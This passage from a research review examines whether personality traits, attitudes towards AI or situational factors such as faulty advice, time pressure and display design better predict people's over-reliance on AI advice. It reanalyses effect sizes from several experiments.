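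The agreeableness result is less certain than the literacy result. Its *p*-value was .03, and the model included seven background measures. Even if none of them mattered, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one would reach significance by luck. The literacy result had a *p*-value of .008, which is harder to attribute to luck.

Neither result concerns over-reliance, because the assistant's arguments were opinions and the budget question had no right answer. Someone who changed their mind may have been persuaded by a reasonable case. Participants also had expert advice, so going against the assistant meant going along with the experts. Yazan and colleagues suggest that this is why agreeable people held to the expert opinion. In an ordinary experiment with one AI adviser, an inclination to go along with others might instead make people more likely to follow the AI.

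The study, which measured trust and reliance in the same 407 people, also makes it difficult to predict behaviour from findings about trust. Agreeable people trusted the assistant more but sided with it less, while people who rated their AI literacy highly trusted its competence less but sided with it more.

Kaplan and colleagues' 2021 meta-analysis, the largest of the older syntheses, pooled 65 articles on trust in AI and found that characteristics of the person, the AI and the shared task all helped to predict trust. But even a well-established link between a trait and trust is little help in predicting who follows bad advice.

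### Attitudes towards AI

Trust in the chatbot was the strongest person-level predictor in the student studies. It correlated at .44 with over-reliance in the pilot, explaining 19% of the variance, and it explained 17% of the variance in appropriate reliance in the larger study. If 100 students were split at the median on both measures, about 32 of the 50 most trusting would be in the half that relied less appropriately. Trust in the assistant's competence also predicted siding with it against the experts (coefficient .21, or about 4% of the variance), and no other measure in these studies was as consistent a predictor.

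All three studies measured trust after the task, so they can't show whether trust affected students' reliance on the chatbot or the experience of using it affected their trust. A student who notices a missing parenthesis in a recommendation will reject it and may trust the chatbot less, while one who misses the error will accept the recommendation and have no reason to lose trust. Trust and over-reliance would then correlate even if trust had no effect on behaviour. In the pilot, students also rated their general trust in AI for programming before they started, and this had no significant link with over-reliance. This suggests that the trust came from the experience, but with 50 students a correlation had to reach about .28 to be significant, so a modest link could have gone unnoticed.

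The food study has the best-timed measure of attitude, because Mei and colleagues asked people beforehand how often conversational AI gives correct information. Those who answered "usually" or "always" were more likely to look at the AI's verdicts, and had 1.41 times the odds of reporting greater reliance on it. This odds ratio isn't directly comparable with the 1.09 for buckpassing, because the first compares two halves of the sample and the second compares people one point apart on a 12-point scale. People one standard deviation above the average on buckpassing had about 1.69 times the odds of people one standard deviation below it. Attitude explains about 1% of the variance and buckpassing about 2%. How much people thought they knew about nutrition mattered at least as much as either.

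An attitude towards AI does not obviously count as a trait. Trust in a particular chatbot after using it is clearly not a trait, since it is what Hoff and Bashir call learned trust. A broader belief about how accurate AI is might last longer, but it should change as AI systems change. Mei and colleagues collected their data between August 2023 and April 2024, and 64 of their 810 participants said they did not know what conversational AI was, so those participants could hardly have had a settled attitude towards it.

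People's opinions of chatbots could still reflect a lasting disposition, such as enthusiasm for every new technology. Testing this would require measuring the attitude in the same people months apart and towards several systems, but each of these AI studies measured its participants only once. Scores on the old complacency scale were at least stable when the same people took it again months later.

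An employer could use people's attitudes toward AI to predict who will over-rely on it next week, even if those attitudes are not traits. But training or better information might change an attitude that comes from experience, so it would make less sense to screen people for it once and treat the result as permanent.

### The results by trait

The table shows the main results and the approximate variance explained. "Siding with the AI" refers to the budget decision, and "asked before" and "asked after" mean before and after the task.

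| Measure | Sample | Outcome | Direction | Variance explained | Did it recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckpassing | 810 | Asking to see the AI's verdict | More | 0.3–0.6% | Tested once |
| Buckpassing | 810 | Self-rated reliance | More | 2% | Tested once |
| Need for cognition | 50 | Appropriate reliance | More | 14% | No |
| Need for cognition | 432 | Appropriate reliance | None | 0.2% | No |
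| Need for cognition | 214 | Accurate feedback | Unclear, not significant | 1% at most | No |
| Open-minded thinking | 214 | Accurate feedback | Reported as less, probably more | 3% at most | Tested once |
| Agreeableness | 407 | Siding with the AI | Less | 2% | Tested once |
| Other Big Five traits | 407 | Siding with the AI | None significant | – | Tested once |
| Self-rated AI literacy | 407 | Siding with the AI | More | 3% | No |
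| Self-rated AI literacy | 432 | Appropriate reliance | None | 0.1% | No |
| Belief that AI is usually right, asked before | 810 | Self-rated reliance | More | 1% | Tested once |
| Trust in the assistant, asked after | 50 | Over-reliance | More | 19% | Yes |
| Trust in the assistant, asked after | 432 | Appropriate reliance | Less | 17% | Yes |
| Trust in the assistant's competence, asked after | 407 | Siding with the AI | More | 4% | Yes |

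Researchers have tested most of the traits in the table only once, so it is still unknown whether those results would recur. Need for cognition is the only trait they have tested three times, and the one large effect came from the smallest sample.

The link between AI literacy and trust differs in direction between studies. Among the 432 students, those who rated their AI literacy higher trusted the chatbot slightly more (*r* = .15), but in the budget study, people with higher self-ratings trusted the assistant's competence slightly less. The results may also depend on how researchers measure literacy. Yazan and colleagues found that people who rated their literacy higher relied on AI more, but they cite research in which people who scored lower on an objective test of AI knowledge were more receptive to it. They suggest that self-ratings may partly reflect confidence. A person who overrates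 their knowledge of AI may also overrate their ability to tell when its advice is good.

The direction of the correlation with agreeableness depends on the outcome measured. In the budget study, more agreeable people trusted the AI more but sided with it over an expert less. Brady and colleagues' averages for automation also linked agreeableness to more trust. Mei and colleagues also cite a survey of students in India and Thailand in which agreeable students used ChatGPT less. None of these outcomes shows whether an agreeable person will accept a wrong answer when no one else is offering a better one.

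## Do the situation and the design matter more, and is the comparison fair?

In the larger studies of people taking advice from AI, traits usually explained 3% or less of the variance in how people used the advice. The rest cannot all be attributed to the situation, such as how good the aid is, how busy the person is, or how the advice looks on the screen, because it also includes luck, passing states and any lasting differences between people that the questionnaires missed. The effect of the situation therefore has to be measured separately, on a scale that allows a comparison with traits.

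### The aid's accuracy

The largest effects in this field come from giving people wrong advice. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list included one medicine dangerous for that patient. For three patients the prescribing system gave no alerts, and for three it gave a correct alert about the dangerous medicine. For the other three it missed the dangerous medicine and gave a false alert about a safe one. The students could open a drug reference at any time and had instructions to always check it.

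Without alerts, students failed to catch the dangerous medicine 49% of the time. Correct alerts cut this to 8%, and the faulty system raised it to 78%. Students left out a safe medicine 7% of the time without alerts, but 64% of the time after a false alert.

Radiologists show a similar pattern. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested score. When the score was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

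These numbers are much larger than any trait effect, but they show only that automation bias exists. Everyone in a study of traits and over-reliance receives wrong advice, and the researchers want to know who follows it. A fair comparison is between a trait and a feature of the situation that makes people follow wrong advice more or less often.

One such feature is how often the aid is right. People tend to rely more on an aid that is usually right, so its rare errors may mislead more of them. The evidence for this is mixed. In the 1993 gauge-monitoring experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between a high and a low accuracy rate. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), students sorted shapes into circles and ellipses with an aid that was right either 82% or 50% of the time. They answered at about the same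 speed with both, although speed is a poor measure of whether they followed the advice.

An aid's actual accuracy may also matter less than how accurate people believe it is. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which the aid was always 75% accurate, but participants heard that it was 60%, 75% or 90% accurate. Those who heard 90% estimated its accuracy fairly well, and the other two groups underestimated it.

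### Difficulty, workload, time pressure and accountability

The best evidence on workload also comes from the 1993 gauge-monitoring experiment, in which people missed few failures unless they had other tasks too. But automation bias can occur with a single task, as it did among Lyell and colleagues' students, who only had to prescribe.

Lyell and colleagues also varied the difficulty. Simple scenarios contained six pieces of information about the patient and the prescriptions, and complex ones contained 17. In some of the simple scenarios, a request to calculate a dose interrupted the student. Neither the added information nor the interruption had a significant effect on automation bias. With the faulty system, students made slightly fewer errors in the complex scenarios. They missed dangerous medicines four percentage points less often and left out safe ones five points less often.

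The extra information barely made the task harder, so this result is weak evidence that difficulty doesn't matter. Without any alerts, students missed 48% of the dangerous medicines in the complex scenarios and 46% in the simple ones. Romeo and Conti report an earlier review's conclusion that the difficulty of checking the aid is what matters, and 17 facts about a patient do not make a drug reference harder to look up.

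Time pressure has a more consistent effect. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* describes a simulated drone task in which people searching for targets were more likely to depend on the automated aid if they were under time pressure. Romeo and Conti describe a similar result from Cao and colleagues (2023). People who had less time to decide after seeing the AI's answer stayed closer to it, while those with more time to study the problem beforehand trusted their own judgement more. The effect was weaker in tasks that needed more reasoning, such as spatial puzzles.

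Following an aid more closely under time pressure can be sensible, because a hurried person may be less accurate than the aid. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Rieger and Manzey in which aids offset some of the harm from time pressure, but people with an aid still did worse than the aid alone would have.

Long sessions may have a similar effect to workload. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, asked 47 people to guess the occupations of 50 people from short biographies, with help from an AI that made one error in every five. Over-reliance generally rose by about 1.5 percentage points with each block of five biographies, or 13 points from the first block to the last. Splitting the work into ten short sessions was meant to prevent this. It made no significant difference to over-reliance, but the sample was too small to show whether the format matters.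 The difference between the session formats is equivalent to a correlation of about .19, which is larger than most of the trait correlations in the AI studies, but with 47 people a correlation has to reach about .29 to be significant.

There is less evidence on accountability, the expectation that a person will have to answer for a decision. Romeo and Conti describe one experiment, by Kupfer and colleagues (2023), in which people selected job candidates with an AI dashboard. Stressing their responsibility for the decision did not significantly change how thoroughly they checked the AI's recommendations, but telling them that the AI could make errors led them to check more. One experiment cannot show that accountability never works, and being told about responsibility is a milder form of it than facing an inquiry.

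### How the advice is displayed

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, tested several displays of AI advice on the same people. The 47 trained tutors and 48 online crowd workers read messages in which a tutor praised a student after a maths problem, and judged whether the praise was effective, for example because it credited effort rather than ability. They judged one set of 20 messages without AI help. On four other sets they also saw a verdict from GPT-4, shown as a bare label, with written reasoning, with key phrases highlighted, or with both reasoning and highlighting. Four of the 20 verdicts in each of these sets were wrong.

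This is how often people gave the wrong answer on the messages that the AI also got wrong:

| Display | Tutors | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% | 54% |
| Label only | 66% | 76% |
| Label and highlighting | 65% | 79% |
| Label and written reasoning | 75% | 80% |
| Label, highlighting and reasoning | 72% | 84% |

Chen and colleagues report that over-reliance differed strongly across conditions (*F*(5,570) = 16.4). *F* compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them, and would be close to 1 if the display made no difference. The gap between tutors and crowd workers looks modest by comparison. With the label only, their over-reliance rates were .66 and .76, a difference that only just reached significance (*p* = .03).

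But the numbers in brackets after the *F* do not fit the experiment. Five displays with 95 people each should give *F*(4,470). Recalculating *F* from the published averages and standard deviations gives almost exactly 16.4 if each person's overall average is counted as a sixth display, so this is probably how the error arose. With only the five real displays, *F* would be about 18.5, and the display would explain about 14% of the variance.

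Nearly all of that comes from the condition without AI. Among the four displays that included the AI's verdict, display explains less than 2% of the variance. Written reasoning raised over-reliance by about six points, and highlighting raised it by about one. The gap between tutors and crowd workers in those four conditions averaged ten points, so once people had the AI's verdict, their group mattered more than the display.

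This doesn't show that traits matter more than design, because the tutors and the crowd workers differed in many ways besides personality. The crowd workers were 17 years older on average, and Chen and colleagues recruited the two groups through different channels. The tutors were also trained in tutoring, which is a learned skill, and even that may not explain the gap, since tutors working alone judged the messages no more accurately than crowd workers (70% against 71%).

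People working alone got 53% of these messages wrong, and the bare label raised this to 71%, so the AI accounts for only about 18 points of the over-reliance rate in that condition.

The timing of the advice may matter more than its format. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024) in which people who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues designed interfaces to make people think first. These reduced over-reliance, but people liked and trusted them less than ordinary explanations, so a company that asked users to choose its display would probably not end up with the safer one.

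### Both kinds of effect on one scale

Experiments on design often report their results as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Studies of traits report correlations. For two groups of equal size, the conversion is:

*r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 4)

To see where the 4 comes from, suppose the standard deviation within each group is 1, and the two averages lie *d*/2 above and below the overall average. The variance between the groups is then *d*²/4, and the variance within them is 1. The share of the total variance that the design explains is *d*²/4 divided by (1 + *d*²/4), which simplifies to *d*²/(*d*² + 4). The correlation is the square root of that share.

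For example, in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), the fullest display of an AI's advice improved people's accuracy in judging used-car prices by *d* = 0.42 over the plainest. This converts to a correlation of about .21, or 4% of the variance, which is no more than a modest trait effect would explain.

Here are the prescribing and tutoring results on the same scale:

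| Comparison | Difference in errors | *r* | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alert against no alerts (Lyell and colleagues) | 57 points | .59 | 35% |
| Missing alert against no alerts (Lyell and colleagues) | 29 points | .30 | 9% |
| AI label against no AI (Chen and colleagues) | 18 points | .38 | 14% |
| Crowd workers against tutors, label only (Chen and colleagues) | 10 points | .21 | 5% |
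| Written reasoning against none (Chen and colleagues) | 6 points | .13 | 2% |
| Highlighting against none (Chen and colleagues) | 1 point | .02 | under 0.1% |

The prescribing figures are only roughly comparable with the others, because they come from yes-or-no outcomes on single prescriptions, while the tutoring figures are averages over four wrong verdicts. Even so, the three differences between faulty advice and no advice are clearly the largest. The differences between ways of giving the advice are no larger than the trait effects.

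Psychologists had a similar argument about behaviour in general decades ago. In 1968 Walter Mischel argued that personality tests rarely correlate with behaviour above .30, which means they usually explain less than 10% of the variance. Funder and Ozer responded in 1983 by converting some of the most famous situation effects to correlations, as they recount in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (2019). These included Milgram's finding that people's obedience to orders to hurt someone depended on how near they were to the experimenter and the victim, and experiments on how hurry and the number of bystanders affect whether people help a stranger. The correlations were between .36 and .42, close to the supposed ceiling for personality.

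A larger review by Richard and colleagues, cited in *The N-Pact Factor* (Fraley and Vazire, 2014), gave a similar result. The average correlation across published effects in social psychology was .22 for situations and .19 for characteristics of the person. Some readers of the 1983 paper concluded that situations don't matter either. Funder and Ozer reject this, since nobody doubted that Milgram had found something important.

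### How far the experimenter varies the situation

A researcher who studies a trait usually measures whatever differences already exist among the participants, while a researcher who studies a situation decides how much the conditions differ. That decision affects how much variance the situation explains.

Suppose a certain increase in time pressure raises over-reliance by *d* = 0.42, or about 4% of the variance, and the effect is proportional to the increase. An experimenter who applied half the increase would get *d* = 0.21, or 1% of the variance, and one who doubled it would get *d* = 0.84, or 15%. Experimenters studying the same process could therefore report that time pressure was trivial, modest or important, depending on how much of it they applied.

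The share also depends on how many people are in each condition, and the formula above assumes two equal groups. If only one person in ten worked under the higher pressure, the same *d* of 0.42 would explain less than 2% of the variance. If every pilot in an airline uses the same alerting system, the system explains none of the differences between those pilots, even if a better one would prevent most of their commission errors. Variance explained measures what makes people in a particular sample differ, not what causes their errors.

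Researchers can also narrow or widen the range of people they study. A sample of medical students probably varies less in ability than the general public, which would weaken correlations with ability. Comparing only the highest and lowest scorers on a questionnaire would make a trait's effect look stronger than it is.

### Testing the same people in every condition

Many design experiments put every participant through every condition, as Chen and colleagues did. This is a sensible way to test whether a design has an effect, because each person serves as their own comparison. It also removes from the calculation the lasting differences between people that traits are supposed to explain.

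Such experiments usually use partial eta squared, the share of the variance that an effect explains after the analysis removes variance from other sources, including lasting differences between people. It is often much larger than the effect's share of the total variance. In the tutoring experiment, partial eta squared for written reasoning was .086, which could be mistaken for 9% of the total variance. On the scale used for traits, the same six-point difference explains about 2%.

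The gap was wider in the experiment with circles and ellipses. Zhang and colleagues report both measures for the students' response times:

| Effect on response time | Partial eta squared | *d* | Variance explained, converted from *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult shapes against easy ones | .79 | 0.95 | 18% |
| Wrong suggestion against right one | .55 | 0.40 | 4% |

The situation's effect was as large as that of a trait that explained 4%, but comparing the 55% with that 4% would make the situation seem to matter about 14 times as much.

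This experiment also removed differences between people more directly. The researchers excluded four of the 36 students because, on the difficult shapes, they gave the right answer less than half the time when the more accurate aid was wrong. The researchers took this as a sign that the students were not engaged. But there were only two possible answers, so these students mostly followed the aid's wrong suggestions, and excluding them may have removed the people with the strongest automation bias. This is reasonable in a study of how quickly people process advice, but not in a study of who over-relies on it.

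### Why the percentage of variance understates small effects

Squaring correlations makes small effects look smaller relative to large ones than they are. Funder and Ozer illustrate this with a game in which a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps whichever coins land heads. The dime matters twice as much as the nickel because it is worth twice as much, and the correlations between each coin's result and the winnings, .89 for the dime and .45 for the nickel, reflect that ratio. Squaring them gives 80% and 20%, which makes the dime appear to matter four times as much.

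In the tutoring experiment, adding the AI's label explained three times as much variance as the difference between the groups, but its correlation was less than twice as large (.38 versus .21). Squaring correlations to get variance explained therefore exaggerates the advantage of situation effects where they are larger.

Small effects can also build up over repeated decisions. Robert Abelson (1985) calculated that a batter's skill explains about 0.3% of the variance in a single turn at bat in major league baseball, a correlation of .056. Skill still matters because a regular player bats about 550 times in a season, and a team of better hitters wins more games.

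An operator who uses an automated aid every day is in a similar position. In Skitka's experiment, someone one standard deviation above average on a trait that correlated at .20 with commission errors would follow about 5.7 more wrong directives in every 100. At that rate, 200 wrong recommendations in a year would lead to about 11 extra errors. This assumes the trait has the same effect each time, which may not be true across different tasks. Funder and Ozer also warn that some effects fade or even reverse with repetition, as when people get used to a stimulus. An operator who has already suffered from a wrong recommendation may check the next one more carefully, whatever their personality.

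Funder and Ozer would call a correlation of .20 medium and of some practical use, and would consider one above .40 probably an overestimate. *Non-Cognitive Predictors*, a 2025 review of what predicts school achievement, argues that correlations up to .20 should count as small. Both sides can agree that the label matters less than the effect's practical consequences.

Effects add up over repeated decisions, which is a good reason not to dismiss traits, but this applies equally to design. A display that leads people to accept six more wrong recommendations in every 100 also does so every day, across everyone who uses it.

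### What is left of the claim that situations dominate

Whether people receive wrong advice, which trait studies keep constant, explains more of the variation in automation bias than traits do. Having to do several tasks at once probably does too, since people in the 1993 study missed few failures when they had only one task. There is little support for the claim that the format of the advice explains more than traits do, and the evidence on accountability and difficulty is too thin to say.

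The narrower claim that a design effect is more useful than a trait effect, even when both explain the same share of the variance, is easier to defend, because a designer can change the situation for everyone who uses an aid but nobody can change all those users' traits.

Suppose a new display reduced over-reliance by *d* = 0.42, and a trait correlated at .21 with over-reliance. Each would explain about 4% of the variance. Adopting the display would lower average over-reliance among an employer's staff by 0.42 standard deviations. Using the trait to hire the better-scoring half of applicants would lower the average by only about 0.17 standard deviations. To match the display, the employer would have to hire only about one applicant in 20. Screening also requires more applicants than jobs, and it does not reduce over-reliance among existing staff.

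The calculation depends on having a display that reduces over-reliance, and such displays are hard to find. In Chen and colleagues' study, written reasoning made people more likely to accept the AI's verdict whether it was right or wrong, so removing it would reduce over-reliance but also lead people to reject more good advice. The interfaces that made people think first did reduce over-reliance, but they took more effort to use, and operators may well switch them off if they can.

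## Do people differ consistently in how much they over-rely?

The questionnaires in these studies explained little, possibly because people have no lasting differences in how much they over-rely on automation. Researchers can test this without a questionnaire by checking whether the people who follow one piece of wrong advice also follow the next. Within a single session they often do, but there is hardly any evidence on whether they still do on another day.

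### Separating people from items and luck

The usual tool for this is a mixed model. Suppose many people each judge several items with an AI's help, and the researchers record whether each person followed each wrong recommendation. The model treats every response as a sum:

response = overall average + person + item + leftover

The person part is how much more readily than average a person follows wrong advice. The item part is how tempting a recommendation is to everybody. The leftover part is everything else, including luck. The model estimates how much each part varies, so the variation attributed to people includes only what luck and the items cannot account for.

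The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the person's share of the total variance:

ICC = person variance / (person variance + item variance + leftover variance)

It is also the expected correlation between two responses by the same person to different items. If it is 0, knowing that someone followed one wrong recommendation doesn't help predict whether they will follow another. If it is 1, each person responds the same way every time.

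For yes-or-no responses, an ICC can look small even when people differ a lot. The model usually works with log odds, a scale on which a 50% chance is 0 and a 73% chance is 1, and it assumes a leftover variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, on that scale. If people had a standard deviation of 1 and the items were all alike, the ICC would be 1/(1 + 3.29), or 23%. But with that same standard deviation, if a typical person followed 65% of wrong recommendations, someone one standard deviation above them would follow 83%, and someone one standard deviation below would follow 41%.

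Skitka's flight simulation allows a rough estimate of the ICC. Students followed 65% of the six wrong directives on average, so luck alone would have produced a variance of 6 × .65 × .35, or about 1.4, in the number each student followed. The actual variance was about 2.9. Consistent differences between students multiply the luck-only variance by 1 + 5 × ICC, so an ICC of about .22 would produce the actual variance. With 39 students, the true ICC could be anywhere from about .1 to .5.

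In the food study by Mei and colleagues, the same calculation gives an ICC of about .25 for how often people asked to see ChatGPT's verdict, far more than the coping questionnaire explained. Both ICCs are for raw yes-or-no responses and would be somewhat higher on the log-odds scale.

### Lasting differences and differences on the day

The person's share of the variation includes both lasting tendencies and temporary states. Someone may follow wrong advice all afternoon because they always do, or because they slept badly. Latent state-trait theory, a framework from personality measurement, separates the two by dividing a person's score on a given day into a lasting part (the trait), a part specific to that occasion, and measurement error.

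Suppose an experimenter gives people two comparable sets of wrong recommendations in one session and a third set a month later. Over-reliance rates on each set have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which is a variance of 400. Luck and other error account for 160 of this. The remaining 240 belongs to the person on that day, and the table shows three ways of dividing it:

| Lasting part | Occasion part | Correlation within the session | Correlation a month apart | Correlation with a perfect trait questionnaire |
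|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 0 | .60 | .60 | .77 |
| 100 | 140 | .60 | .25 | .50 |
| 0 | 240 | .60 | 0 | 0 |

Two sets from the same session share both the lasting part and the occasion part, so they correlate at 240/400 = .60 in every row. Sets a month apart share only the lasting part. A questionnaire that measured only the lasting part, without error, would correlate with the behaviour at the square root of that part's share of the variance, for example √(100/400) = .50.

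An experimenter who runs one session sees only the third column, which is the same in every row. Adding more questions would reduce the effect of luck, but a person who is tired for the first 20 questions is probably still tired for the next 20. Separating the two parts requires testing the same people again on another occasion. If the last row is correct, people will differ a great deal in every experiment, but no personality questionnaire will predict who over-relies.

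### The used-car experiment

In the experiment on used-car prices, the estimated variance between people was almost exactly zero. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 listings from a pool of 64, with recommendations GPT-5.1 had generated in advance. The AI was right on 12 of each person's listings and wrong on the other four.

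Mishra and colleagues fitted a mixed model to all 3,840 judgements. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation was 0.929 between listings and 0.0004 between people. Listings therefore account for 21% of the total variance (0.929²/(0.929² + 3.29)), and people for practically none. If people judged a typical listing correctly 65% of the time, they would be right 82% of the time on a listing one standard deviation easier and 42% of the time on one a standard deviation harder.

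Much of the difference between listings comes from whether the AI was right. People were right on 72% of the listings where the AI was right and 39% of those where it was wrong, and the statistical model had no separate term for this. By a rough calculation, the AI's correctness accounts for a little under half of the variance between listings.

People may differ in how much they over-rely even though the result, at face value, means that they do not, because the model predicted whether the final decision was correct, not whether the person accepted the advice. A person who accepts more advice gets more answers right where the AI is right and fewer where it is wrong, so differences in acceptance partly cancel out. Someone who accepts a share *a* of all recommendations can expect 12*a* correct answers from the good ones and 4(1 − *a*) from the bad ones. A person who accepts 90% would get about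 11 of 16 right, and a person who accepts 60% would get about nine. Their over-reliance rates differ by 30 percentage points, but their accuracy differs by only 15.

Some differences in how much people over-rely don't show up in their overall accuracy. People who knew more about car prices were more likely to reject the AI's wrong recommendations (an odds ratio of about 1.18 per standard deviation of self-rated expertise, *p* = .025). But they were no more accurate overall, which was the outcome in the model (1.01, *p* = .77), perhaps because they also rejected more good advice. Propensity to trust had no significant link with accuracy either (1.05, *p* = .16), but it could still have affected which advice people accepted, so the experiment can't settle whether it matters.

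Sixteen judgements per person are also too few to detect modest differences. People's accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points. Luck alone would have produced about 11.4 if everyone had had the same chances of being right (72% when the AI was right and 39% when it was wrong). That leaves almost no variation to attribute to differences between people, but the comparison has a margin of error. Even with 240 people, the study could have missed real differences in accuracy with a standard deviation of about five points. A difference in acceptance produces a difference half as large in accuracy, so true acceptance rates could have a standard deviation of about ten points. Since the average acceptance rate was about 70%, about a third of people could have a true rate below 60% or above 80%.

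An estimate this close to zero also looks more precise than it is. A variance cannot be negative, so when people's scores vary no more than they would by chance, the software returns zero or something very near it. This often happens when the real differences are small and each person has answered only a few questions. The figure of 0.0004 means that Mishra and colleagues detected no differences between people, though small ones may still exist.

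### Two wrong recommendations as a test

In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) measured over-reliance itself. In their first experiment, 147 online workers spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to fictional aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own logical rules linking symptoms to medicines, and the participant had to find the best medicine. A timer showed a suggested time of one minute per alien.

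An AI often recommended a medicine, either before or after the participant answered. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Swaroop and colleagues counted it as over-reliance whenever a participant's answer matched a wrong or second-best recommendation.

Swaroop and colleagues split participants at the median into over-reliers and the rest. In the first ten minutes, every fourth question, starting with the third, was a probe on which the AI's recommendation was deliberately wrong. A statistical model that used only people's responses to two probes put 92% of them in the correct half. Adding response times, general reliance on the AI, need for cognition and openness did not make the model more accurate.

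The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because the probes counted towards the score they were supposed to predict. The paper's introduction describes the outcome as over-reliance on subsequent trials, but the method section defines it as the rate over all questions in the first half of the session, including the probes. At the participants' average pace, a person would have answered about 15 questions in that half and seen perhaps seven imperfect recommendations, two of them the probes.

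Overlap of this kind produces some accuracy even when people don't differ consistently. If everyone had the same 50% chance of following each of the seven recommendations, classifying people by their responses to two of them would still have put about two-thirds in the correct half. Swaroop and colleagues also appear to have tested the model on the same people they fitted it to. But 92% is well above two-thirds, so people probably were consistent, though less so than that figure suggests.

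It is also unsurprising that the personality scores added nothing to the prediction, because the probes measure nearly the same behaviour as the outcome. A trait could cause people to over-rely and still not improve a prediction based on their earlier over-reliance. Similarly, if someone has just failed two hearing tests, knowing their age adds little to a prediction about the third, even if age caused their hearing loss.

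The same team's earlier experiments, in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), avoid the overlap by comparing separate halves of a session. In one experiment, participants treated aliens for 20 minutes, and the researchers split them at the median on over-reliance in the first ten minutes and again in the last ten. The test statistics (χ² = 19.6 for 130 people without timers and 16.1 for 136 people with them) imply that 67 to 69% of people stayed in the same half of the ranking, compared with 50% by chance. If over-reliance follows a bell curve, that corresponds to a correlation between .5 and .6, close to the within-session figure in the example above.

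This consistency may depend on conditions staying the same. In another of the 2023 experiments, participants worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between shifts with and without timers. Over-reliance in the first shift predicted over-reliance in the other three when the first shift had timers (*p* = .006), but not when it had none (*p* = .64). The researchers concluded that people change their behaviour after experiencing time pressure. But the group that started without timers had only 41 people, too few to show that its result differs from the other group's.

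### Adapting the AI to the person

In their second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues used the classification to tailor the help people received. After two probes, about six minutes into the session, they labelled each of 526 people an over-relier or not and randomly assigned them one of four kinds of assistance. One kind matched the person's label. Over-reliers who received it saw the AI's recommendation first when the AI was certain and didn't see it when the AI was uncertain, while the others mostly saw the recommendation first. A second kind gave people the assistance designed for the opposite group.

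The table shows how much more or less accurate people were than the AI, in percentage points:

| Assistance after the two probes | Over-reliers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the person's label | +3 | +5 |
| Designed for the opposite group | −3 | +8 |
| Recommendation always shown first | −3 | +9 |
| Random mix | −10 | +9 |

Over-reliers were significantly more accurate with matched assistance than with any other kind. The kind of assistance did not significantly affect accuracy among the other participants or in the sample as a whole (*p* = .11).

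These results are better evidence of consistency than the 92%, because the accuracy figures come from questions that people answered after the probes. The two groups' accuracy differed by 12 points when everyone saw the recommendation first and by 19 points with the random mix. A person's responses to two wrong recommendations therefore helped predict their accuracy for the rest of the session.

The labels may reflect skill or effort as much as a readiness to follow the AI, because a person who is bad at logic puzzles, or who is not trying, would accept wrong recommendations and also get later puzzles wrong. The gain in this experiment also depended on the AI being uncertain exactly when it was wrong, so that hiding its uncertain recommendations hid all the wrong ones. An ordinary AI system would sometimes be confidently wrong.

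The labels were still informative, because hiding wrong recommendations helped over-reliers but not the others. People in the less reliant group who received the same assistance as over-reliers did about as well as those who always saw the recommendation first (+8 versus +9).

These results don't show that over-reliance is a trait. The observations all fell within 20 minutes, and some of what looked like a personal tendency may have been a habit that people formed in their first few minutes of using the AI. Swaroop and colleagues suspect that over-reliance depends on the task, the form of the assistance and how the person feels that day. They recommend estimating it again whenever someone starts a new task.

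The used-car and alien experiments also conflict less than they seem to. The used-car model predicted accuracy, while the alien experiments measured over-reliance directly. The tasks differed too, because participants who worked through an alien's rules could find out for certain that the AI was wrong, so differences in effort led to differences in over-reliance. Participants looking at a used car had no such way to check the price, so a careful person may have been fooled as often as a careless one.

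### Personality scores in the alien experiments

The first experiment's links with personality are weaker than they first appear. Swaroop and colleagues report that over-reliers scored lower on need for cognition (−0.41, *p* = .038) and on openness (−0.47, *p* = .020), and they describe their test as a Pearson correlation. But these figures cannot be correlations, because in a sample of 147, a correlation of −.41 would have a *p*-value below one in a million. The reported *p*-values fit correlations of about −.17 and −.19, which explain 3% to 4% of the variance.

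The coefficients are probably regression slopes or differences in points on the questionnaire scale. The 2023 paper has a similar problem. It reports a correlation of −.04 between response time and over-reliance, with a *p*-value of .0008, but an actual correlation of −.04 would not be statistically significant in a group of fewer than 140 people.

Here are the correlations with being an over-relier that the *p*-values imply for the two experiments:

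| Trait | 147 people | 526 people |
|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | −.17 | −.07, not significant |
| Openness | −.19 | Not significant |
| Agreeableness | Not significant | .10 |
| Neuroticism | Not significant | At least −.14 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | Not measured | At least −.14 |

No trait had a significant link in both experiments, though both used the same task and recruited participants from the same website. The second experiment's classification was based on only two probes, which would weaken any correlation, but that cannot explain why agreeableness and neuroticism were significant only in that experiment.

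Actively open-minded thinking had the largest coefficient in the second experiment (−0.51, *p* < .001). If people's scores varied by about one point, the trait would explain roughly 5% to 7% of the variance, more than any other trait explained in the larger AI studies. The direction also fits the probable correction to the result by Ghosh and colleagues. This is one result from one task, but the trait is a better candidate for further testing than need for cognition.

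### Sleep loss and time of day

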